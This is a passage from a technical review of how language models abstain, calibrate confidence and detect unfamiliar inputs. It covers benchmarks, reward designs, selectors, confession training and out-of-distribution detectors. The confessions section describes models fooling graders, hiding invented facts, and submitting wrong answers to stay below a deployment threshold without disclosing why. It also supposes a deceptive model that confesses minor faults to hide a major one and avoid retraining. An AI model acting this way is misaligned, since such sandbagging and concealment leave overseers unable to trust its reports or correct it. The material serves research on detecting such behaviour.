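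The results ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting them reason more improved their accuracy but generally made them worse at abstaining.

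The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but the model then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. This is a silent failure because the answer shown to the user omits the doubt. It also suggests that someone monitoring the reasoning could sometimes detect the problem.

These results are from 2025, and the models are now several generations old. The scores also came from an automatic judge that agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. But the general problem still appeared in 2026, when Sadi and colleagues tested models on questions with key details removed.

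### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the model has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

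The test's main score, or index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers scores 0. Because a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, a model improves its expected score by guessing whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. That threshold may be acceptable for a quiz but is too low for a question about a drug dose.

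The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, a group that also includes abstentions and partly right answers. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 68% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 70%. It answers 70% of the remaining 32% wrongly, or about 22% of all questions. If there are no partly right answers, it abstains on the other 10%. Its index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, 68 − 22, or about 46.

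Claude Fable 5.1 has almost exactly this profile on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version of the test launched in October 2026. It had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but came third on the index with 46, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54 and had a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies it got about 59% of questions right and about 5% wrong. Excluding partly right answers, about 24% of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's.

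A model that declines to answer nearly every question will have a low hallucination rate, even if it could answer few of them correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its index was no higher than 46, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, while Fable 5.1 again led in accuracy.

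The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model that got 68% of questions right, got 22% wrong and abstained on 10% learns the answers to every question it used to decline. It now gets 78% right and makes the same errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 69% to 100% because it no longer abstains. Readers therefore need to see the accuracy alongside the rate.

Models can improve on both accuracy and hallucination rate. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The two versions are not directly comparable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The newer one has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out many that had become too easy.

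OpenAI's own hallucination figures for the same models were far lower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the company's launch post first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company later changed them to 2% and 9.4%. Both sources show an improvement, but rates as far apart as 2% and 51% can't be measuring the same thing. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless the publisher also gives the questions, the instructions and the denominator.

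Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' recommendation to reward abstention in the main scores that developers compete on, not just in specialist tests.

### What short questions leave out

In all these tests, each question stands alone and the model has one chance to answer or decline. An agent that spends hours on a software project, however, makes many decisions that depend on one another. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. The agent could be perfectly calibrated about every step and still deliver a faulty result without warning, unless it also estimated the chance that the whole result was right.

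Knowing when to abstain is also harder in a long task. An agent that is unsure of a fact can look it up, run a test, make an assumption or ask its user. Stopping at every doubt would make it useless, while a wrong assumption early on may spoil the work that follows. Tests of factual recall without tools do not measure how well a model makes these choices.

Benchmarks for longer work don't necessarily measure whether a model knows when it does not know. In AA-Briefcase, which sets agents tasks from business projects lasting several weeks, the agent can't ask anyone a question. Artificial Analysis instructs it to record its assumptions in a final summary and to abandon a task only if it is truly impossible. The company's Harvey LAB-AA test gives no credit for legal work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This penalises invention in a finished document,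 but it does not measure whether the agent would have stopped to ask a lawyer when it became unsure.

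## Training experiments that reward admitting uncertainty and mistakes

A model may abstain because its confidence is low, or because a question resembles others it has learned to decline. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the model's confidence and seeing whether its abstentions change, but not by counting abstentions alone. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

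Researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions without letting it abstain, and recorded its confidence in each answer. They then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty, topic or wording of the question did. When its confidence was about 77%, it was as likely to answer as to abstain.

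This is only a correlation, so the researchers intervened on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model whose internal activations they could change. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this difference to the model's activations on new questions raised its confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of the questions. At the strongest settings, adding the difference reduced this to 7.0%, and subtracting it increased abstention to 66.5%.

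Kumaran and colleagues attribute about 67% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. These two contributions may be harder to separate than the figures suggest, because the researchers chose the two sets of questions partly by how much probability Gemma assigned to abstaining. The intervention may therefore also have directly changed the model's tendency to abstain.

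A model's confidence can determine when it abstains without reliably separating its right answers from its wrong ones. With lowered confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With raised confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, the lower-confidence setting avoided about 294 errors but lost about 301 right answers. Training therefore has to make confidence a better predictor of correctness, as well as make the model more likely to abstain when its confidence is low.

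### How ordinary training distorts confidence

Moon compared models before and after preference training and showed that this training makes them overconfident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why models could be well calibrated before it. They grouped a model's repeated answers to the same question by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence.

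Suppose a pretrained model gives 70% probability to answers with a certain meaning, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by moving some of that probability elsewhere, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. But the model can make this one only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach. That is harder when it reasons step by step, and even pretrained models were poorly calibrated in that case. Models were also poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning had turned them into assistants.

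Assistant training may also bias a model towards its own answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user. This is a problem for P(True), a method in which a model checks its own answers. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the confidence these models state in words is better calibrated than their token probabilities.

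### A reward for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned high rewards. Reasoning models usually earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence, q, after each answer, and changed the reward to

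reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. It gives these rewards:

| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |

A confident error now carries ten times the penalty of a hesitant one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence scores 0.09 on average, while stating 95% scores -0.33.

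The Brier penalty alone would give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Adding the reward for correctness removes that incentive. An answer with probability p of being right, honestly reported, then scores p² on average, so even an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores higher than a deliberate error, which scores zero. A logarithmic penalty would not work, because the honest 30% answer would average about −0.31, which is worse than the deliberate error's zero.

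Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and maths. In the table, lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better.

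| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unseen datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

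After training with the ordinary reward, the model had a calibration error of 37% on HotpotQA, equal to its error rate, as would happen if it gave nearly 100% confidence every time. The calibration reward almost eliminated this calibration error with little loss of accuracy. The improvement partly carried over to the unseen datasets, but the average gap there between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

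To test whether the model had learned only to write cautious-sounding paragraphs, the researchers asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA barely fell, from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the calibration reward to skip that reasoning, its error rose only to 0.09, which suggests that the reward mattered much more than the written reasoning.

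The separate classifier, a second model trained to judge the first one's answers, did better in maths, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for the calibration reward. The two had the same calibration error. A warm-up on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis closed the AUROC gap, but accuracy on unseen datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### How rewarding abstention can silence a model

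Another approach turns the scores behind Chow's rule into rewards: 1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ideal decision-maker would then answer only when its confidence exceeded Chow's threshold. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions, training instead pushes a model towards abstaining on everything.

Let s be the probability that the model answers. The strength of the training signal for this decision is proportional to s(1 − s). If the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them would lose points, s falls. It can fall for easy questions too, because the same parameters control the decision for both. As s falls from 50% to 0.1%, the factor s(1 − s) shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.001, so the rewards for answering easy questions have almost no effect. Developers usually add a penalty for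 drifting from the original model, but the same factor weakens that too. The average reward still rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress.

Che and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 easy questions, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it still knew most of the answers. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. The 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and almost never answered for about 6,000 steps before partly recovering.

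They also found that a common training method can undo the designer's choice of penalty for wrong answers. The method samples a group of responses to each question and rescales their rewards by how much the rewards vary. If a group has one wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, rescaling makes a penalty of 4.5 equivalent to a penalty of 1. The model then learns to answer when it is at least 50% confident, instead of the intended 82%.

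Che and colleagues built their training sets to meet the conditions for collapse, and other groups have rewarded abstention without runaway refusal. But *KARL* (2026) describes a similar irreversible collapse with simple rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only after deployment. On the same mix of questions, this raised the smaller model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They gave correctness twice the weight that Damani and colleagues did. With equal weights, a model that states 0% confidence earns zero whether it is right or wrong, so it has no incentive to improve. Che and colleagues read confidence from the model's internal activations, so their experiment doesn't show that the model would report the same confidence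 in words.

### A separate selector

A separate selector can also decide whether to release each answer or abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. To build the selector, they trained an add-on to predict which of the model's answers were right, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and calibrated it on another 500 questions. The baseline was the original model's P(True), calibrated in the same way.

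For a stated threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which did not appear in the reinforcement learning. The table averages coverage and score over both thresholds, and shows the best of four reinforcement-learning variants:

| | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Selective risk | Score |
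|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released about 50% more answers than the baseline, with a lower error rate. The reinforcement-learning results varied too much between runs to show which training choices helped.

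Reinforcement learning made the model abstain more but barely taught it to adjust to the stakes. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the model's coverage fell by only 2 percentage points, as much as in a control whose reward never depended on the threshold. The selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%. One possible reason is that when every sampled response to a question is an answer rather than an abstention, raising the threshold lowers all their rewards equally, so comparing them gives the model no information about the threshold.

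None of the methods transferred well to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. All of them scored below zero, so a system that always abstained would have done better. The automatic grader had rejected some valid answers, but correcting a sample of its errors raised the selector's score only to −0.004. The comparison between methods is also uneven because reinforcement learning used 504 training questions and the selector used 2,000.

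Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They adjusted each selector's threshold to match the coverage (the share of questions answered) of the model trained to abstain. TruthRL, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, had an average selective risk (the error rate on answered questions) of 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the original model with semantic entropy as its selector.

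The two systems were almost equally good at choosing which questions not to answer. The original model would have been wrong on about 84% or 85% of the questions each one withheld. TruthRL did better because its training had also taught the model to answer more questions correctly, so its result is weaker evidence for abstention training than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only for accuracy and added a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. This lowered the risk to 26.0%. The advantage over TruthRL was small and appeared in only 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of the abstention reward.

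The selector's clearer advantage is that an operator can adjust coverage at any time by changing its threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with a different abstention reward usually moved coverage by less than 5 percentage points. But the selector needs maintenance when the model changes. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe held up because the researchers refitted it afterwards. A developer who updated the model but kept the old selector might get no warning that the selector had stopped working.

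### Confessions

The rewards described so far require someone to know the right answer during training. In longer tasks, nobody may know it, and the model may fail by breaking an instruction rather than by getting a fact wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a different design for such cases. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message tells it to write a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating does not lower that reward.

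In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, but these counts were wrong. In its confession, it marked the instruction as not followed.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke cheating, invented facts and other violations. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Some cases involved no violation, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a breakdown for five tests of invented facts. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9%, so it failed to confess about 7% of its inventions. In another 11% of cases it confessed to an invention that had not happened, so about one confession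 in five was a false alarm. These rates are approximate because the published shares add up to only 95.3%. The model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of the 12 tests overall.

The model that scores confessions can make mistakes, so a false confession might also earn a high reward. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the task grader, so cheating earns more on average. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of success, an honest one earns more as long as the confession grader accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to exactly where it cheated.

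An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports the argument. On tasks like the letter, the model learned to fool the grader about its main answers, yet the rate at which it admitted breaking instructions rose to nearly 100%. The same grader scored both the answers and the admissions.

OpenAI found that nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not detect its mistake. This is a basic limit of the method, since a model cannot confess to an error it has not detected, such as giving the wrong birthday. OpenAI also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

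These tests tempted the model to break instructions but gave it little obvious reason to hide this afterwards. A deceptive model might expect an honest confession to lead to retraining or shutdown, which the confession reward does not offset. It could admit minor faults and deny the one that mattered. It could also confess honestly throughout training and testing, and earn the same rewards as an honest model. Calibration rewards have the same weakness because they apply only to graded questions.

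In the follow-up by Barak and colleagues, confession training generally made the model's admissions more explicit, but it seemed to make them less explicit in a test where a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not disclose that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but an overseer would most need to know the motive.

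The researchers also compared confessions with monitoring the model's written reasoning. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse when it read the confession than when it read the reasoning. A confession follows a fixed structure, so it may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Other researchers have tried to reveal hidden aims more directly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 short dialogues in which a model answers a factual question, half the time wrongly, and then says truthfully whether the answer was correct. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained in this way also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a separate set of weights to report honestly. These weights are switched off while the main model works, so training them cannot change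 the main model's behaviour. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to report covert misbehaviour as it happened. In their tests, this cut GPT-4.1's rate of successful, undetected attacks from 56% to 6%.

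## Benchmark tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors compute a score from the numbers a network produces while processing an input, so they do not need the model to report its own mistakes. Researchers have tested dozens of these scores, mostly on image classifiers. The scores tend to work well on inputs that are very different from the training data and much less well on inputs that are only slightly different.

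### Four detectors

An image classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers called features. It then combines the features into one raw score, or logit, for each class it knows, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, uses the highest of these probabilities:

confidence(x) = max p(c | x), taken over all classes c.

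If no class gets a high probability, the detector treats the image as unfamiliar. This takes almost no extra computation, but it discards some information, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In a network with two classes, logits of 10 and 7 give the first class a probability of 95%, and so do logits of 3 and 0, although the network responded much more weakly in the second case. The energy score, which Liu and co-authors introduced in 2020, keeps this difference:

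energy(x) = −ln Σ exp(logit of c), summed over all classes c.

The energy is −10.05 in the first case and −3.05 in the second. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar image.

Lee and co-authors (2018) used the features instead. Their method finds the average features μ of the training images in each class, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance from an image with features z to a class is

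d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

Suppose cat images have two features that average zero and vary independently, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. The formula then becomes √[(z₁/4)² + (z₂/1)²]. An image at (6, 0) is 6 units from the average but has a Mahalanobis distance of only 1.5. An image at (0, 3) is only 3 units from the average, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3. It is more unusual because cat images rarely differ that much in the second feature.

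The matrix also accounts for features that rise and fall together. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The correction can make a large difference in practice. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Detecting toxicity by distance from the average safe text gave an AUROC of 0.733 with ordinary distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance.

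Outlier exposure, which dates from 2019, changes the training instead of the score. The network also sees sample outliers, and training pushes it to give every class the same probability on them:

loss = loss on labelled images + α × loss on outliers,

where α sets how much the outliers count. A classifier with ten classes should give each class 10% on an outlier, so the highest probability becomes a better warning.

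### One image set against another

The usual test trains a classifier on one set of images, then mixes new images from that set with images from another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, standardised these tests and ran about 40 methods through them. One benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its "near" unfamiliar sets show other kinds of object, while its "far" sets show digits, textures and scenery. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The table gives AUROC for near and far sets:

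| Detector | CIFAR-10: near | Far | CIFAR-100: near | Far | ImageNet: near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.81 | – | – |

The gap on ImageNet exists partly because the researchers sorted its unfamiliar sets into near and far by how hard they were to detect. Even the strongest detector of ImageNet outliers, ASH, which trims the network's activations before computing a score, reached 0.96 on the far sets but only 0.78 on the near ones. On CIFAR-10, ASH did worse than using the highest probability as the score, and no detector was best on every test. Outlier exposure had the best near score on CIFAR-100 because its sample outliers resembled one of the test sets.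 It had no such advantage on the far sets, which looked quite different from those samples.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can also raise many false alarms. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists results for OpenMax, an older detector, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. OpenMax had an AUROC of 0.87 for images from CIFAR-100, but a threshold that caught 95% of them also flagged 48% of CIFAR-10 images. For handwritten digits, the false alarm rate was 23%. At these rates, nearly all alarms would be false if unfamiliar inputs were rare.

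A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. As accuracy increased across the versions, detection first improved and then got worse.

Some newer detectors achieve high scores by fitting themselves to sample outliers. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, asked whether such detectors learn to recognise novelty or just the sample. They fitted detectors to half of an unfamiliar set and tested them on the other half, which is the usual check. They then fitted the detectors to different unfamiliar sets and tested them on the same images as before. The AUROCs, averaged over several networks, were:

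| What the detector fits | ImageNet: same set | New set | CIFAR-100: same set | New set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 13 summary measures | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| All the features | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that scored best in the usual test did worse on a new dataset than a detector with no fitting at all. A deployed detector faces this harder test, because nobody can supply samples in advance of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation set, which is common practice, did not inflate the results.

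Faulty tests can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes an audit in which a detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, and the training data already included memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of image sets for the same mistake and flagged one, which is hard to separate anyway.

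### Why an unfamiliar image can be more likely

Flagging images to which a generative model assigns a low probability density can fail badly as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how improbable new images were under the model, in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers, which are unlike anything in the training set.

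Glow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. But the effect does not run in both directions, as a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Their pixels have about the same average values but vary less, which places them nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. If two sets have the same average, the difference in their log-likelihoods is approximately

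½ × curvature × (variance of new set − variance of training set).

The log density curves downwards around its peak, so the curvature there is negative and a smaller variance makes the whole expression positive. For example, the log density of a one-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has a curvature of −1. Data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 has a higher average log density than data from the distribution itself, by ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375.

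The researchers derived the result for a simplified version of Glow and call the approximation crude, but they could check its prediction that an image with less variation in its pixels gets a higher likelihood. Greying images reduces this variation, and it did raise their likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits.

The most likely outcome can be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but real runs nearly always contain about 600 heads because there are far more sequences with about that many. A detector should therefore check whether an input is typical as well as whether it is likely. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) does this with a reversible model that turns familiar images into random noise. If the model turns a new image into something that fails a statistical test for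 ordinary noise, the detector flags the image.

### What familiar examples cannot teach

Every detector relies on some assumption about unfamiliar inputs, because familiar examples do not determine what unfamiliar ones will look like. Fang and co-authors proved a formal version of this in 2022. In their setup, a learner is trained only on labelled familiar examples. It succeeds if its error rate approaches that of the best rule available to it as the number of examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. They showed that no learner can succeed in general if there is no limit on what those inputs may look like.

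To see why, suppose a detector can tell only whether a photograph shows day or night, and the familiar photographs are evenly split between the two. After deployment, half of all photographs will be unfamiliar. The share of photographs on which each rule is wrong depends on what those look like:

| Rule | Unfamiliar photographs all show night | All show day |
|---|---|---|
| Flag night | 25% | 75% |
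| Flag day | 75% | 25% |
| Flag everything or nothing | 50% | 50% |

The training photographs are the same in both cases, so even a million of them would not help the learner choose.

The example depends on familiar and unfamiliar photographs overlapping, but ruling out overlap is not always enough. A detector that can only draw a straight line through feature space cannot enclose the familiar examples, so unfamiliar inputs may fall on the same side of the line. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) states that when the two kinds never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, the learner must be able to choose from essentially every possible rule to succeed. It can then memorise the familiar inputs and flag everything else. This fails for photographs, because nearly every new one differs from all earlier ones in at least a few pixels. A practical detector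 must therefore decide which differences matter.

The strict standard requires the same number of examples to be enough for every case. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several of the negative results become positive if the number can depend on the case.

*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) examines detectors trained on unlabeled data. These detectors cannot detect a new class if what they learn is statistically independent of the labels that define the familiar classes. For example, a detector that learned only about backgrounds would miss a new animal in a familiar field.

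### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores will not fix the underlying problem, which is that these methods do not measure whether an input comes from a different source. The highest class probability and the energy score reflect how sure a classifier is about which of its own classes to choose, while Mahalanobis distance reflects how unusual the input's features are.

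The researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network was 95% accurate on the three classes, but its training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

Uncertainty scores are a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and classifiers are unsure which one to name. In the researchers' tests, uncertainty scores distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also confident about many unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

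Li and colleagues then measured how well the best possible detection score could perform. They trained a classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a hard set was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1, because the network's features lacked some of the information needed to tell the two kinds of image apart. Practical detectors did worse, largely because irrelevant features obscured the useful ones. Choosing the best features for a particular unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one set made detection worse on others. Lee and Kang later found a similar problem with fitted detectors.

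Outlier exposure also has a drawback. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which a good classifier should still get right. They conclude that developers need to decide whether a system should cope with a change or report it.

Later researchers accept much of this criticism but dispute how widely it applies. Balachandran points out that correcting a faulty benchmark can remove some apparent failures. But the corrected tests also support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled outliers had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it.

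*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, suggests comparing detectors with a classifier trained with labelled outliers to tell which failures a better detector could fix. On two of its five tasks, the classifier reached about 0.60 while the detectors averaged about 0.52, so a better detector could help. On the other three, even the classifier was at chance, so those cases probably need a network with different features.

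Another response is to judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues proposed in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). *CURE-OOD* (2026) studied models that predict how long patients will survive, across 16 combinations of task and change in the data. How easy a change was to detect was only weakly related to how much it harmed the predictions, with a correlation of 0.26 for one of the main detectors.

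The older scores may still be useful for other tasks. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on recordings of brain activity. The classifier's highest predicted probability barely separated altered recordings from normal ones, but it predicted which answers were right, except when confidence was very high. Another detector separated the recordings extremely well, and the classifier's accuracy on the altered ones was close to chance. The study recommends using both signals.

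### Text that may already be in the training data

*AP-OOD* (2026) notes that most image detectors assume a classifier with a fixed list of classes, which a language model does not have. One way around this is to treat the choice of the next token as a classification. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts image methods in this way to detect errors in a model's reasoning from a single answer.

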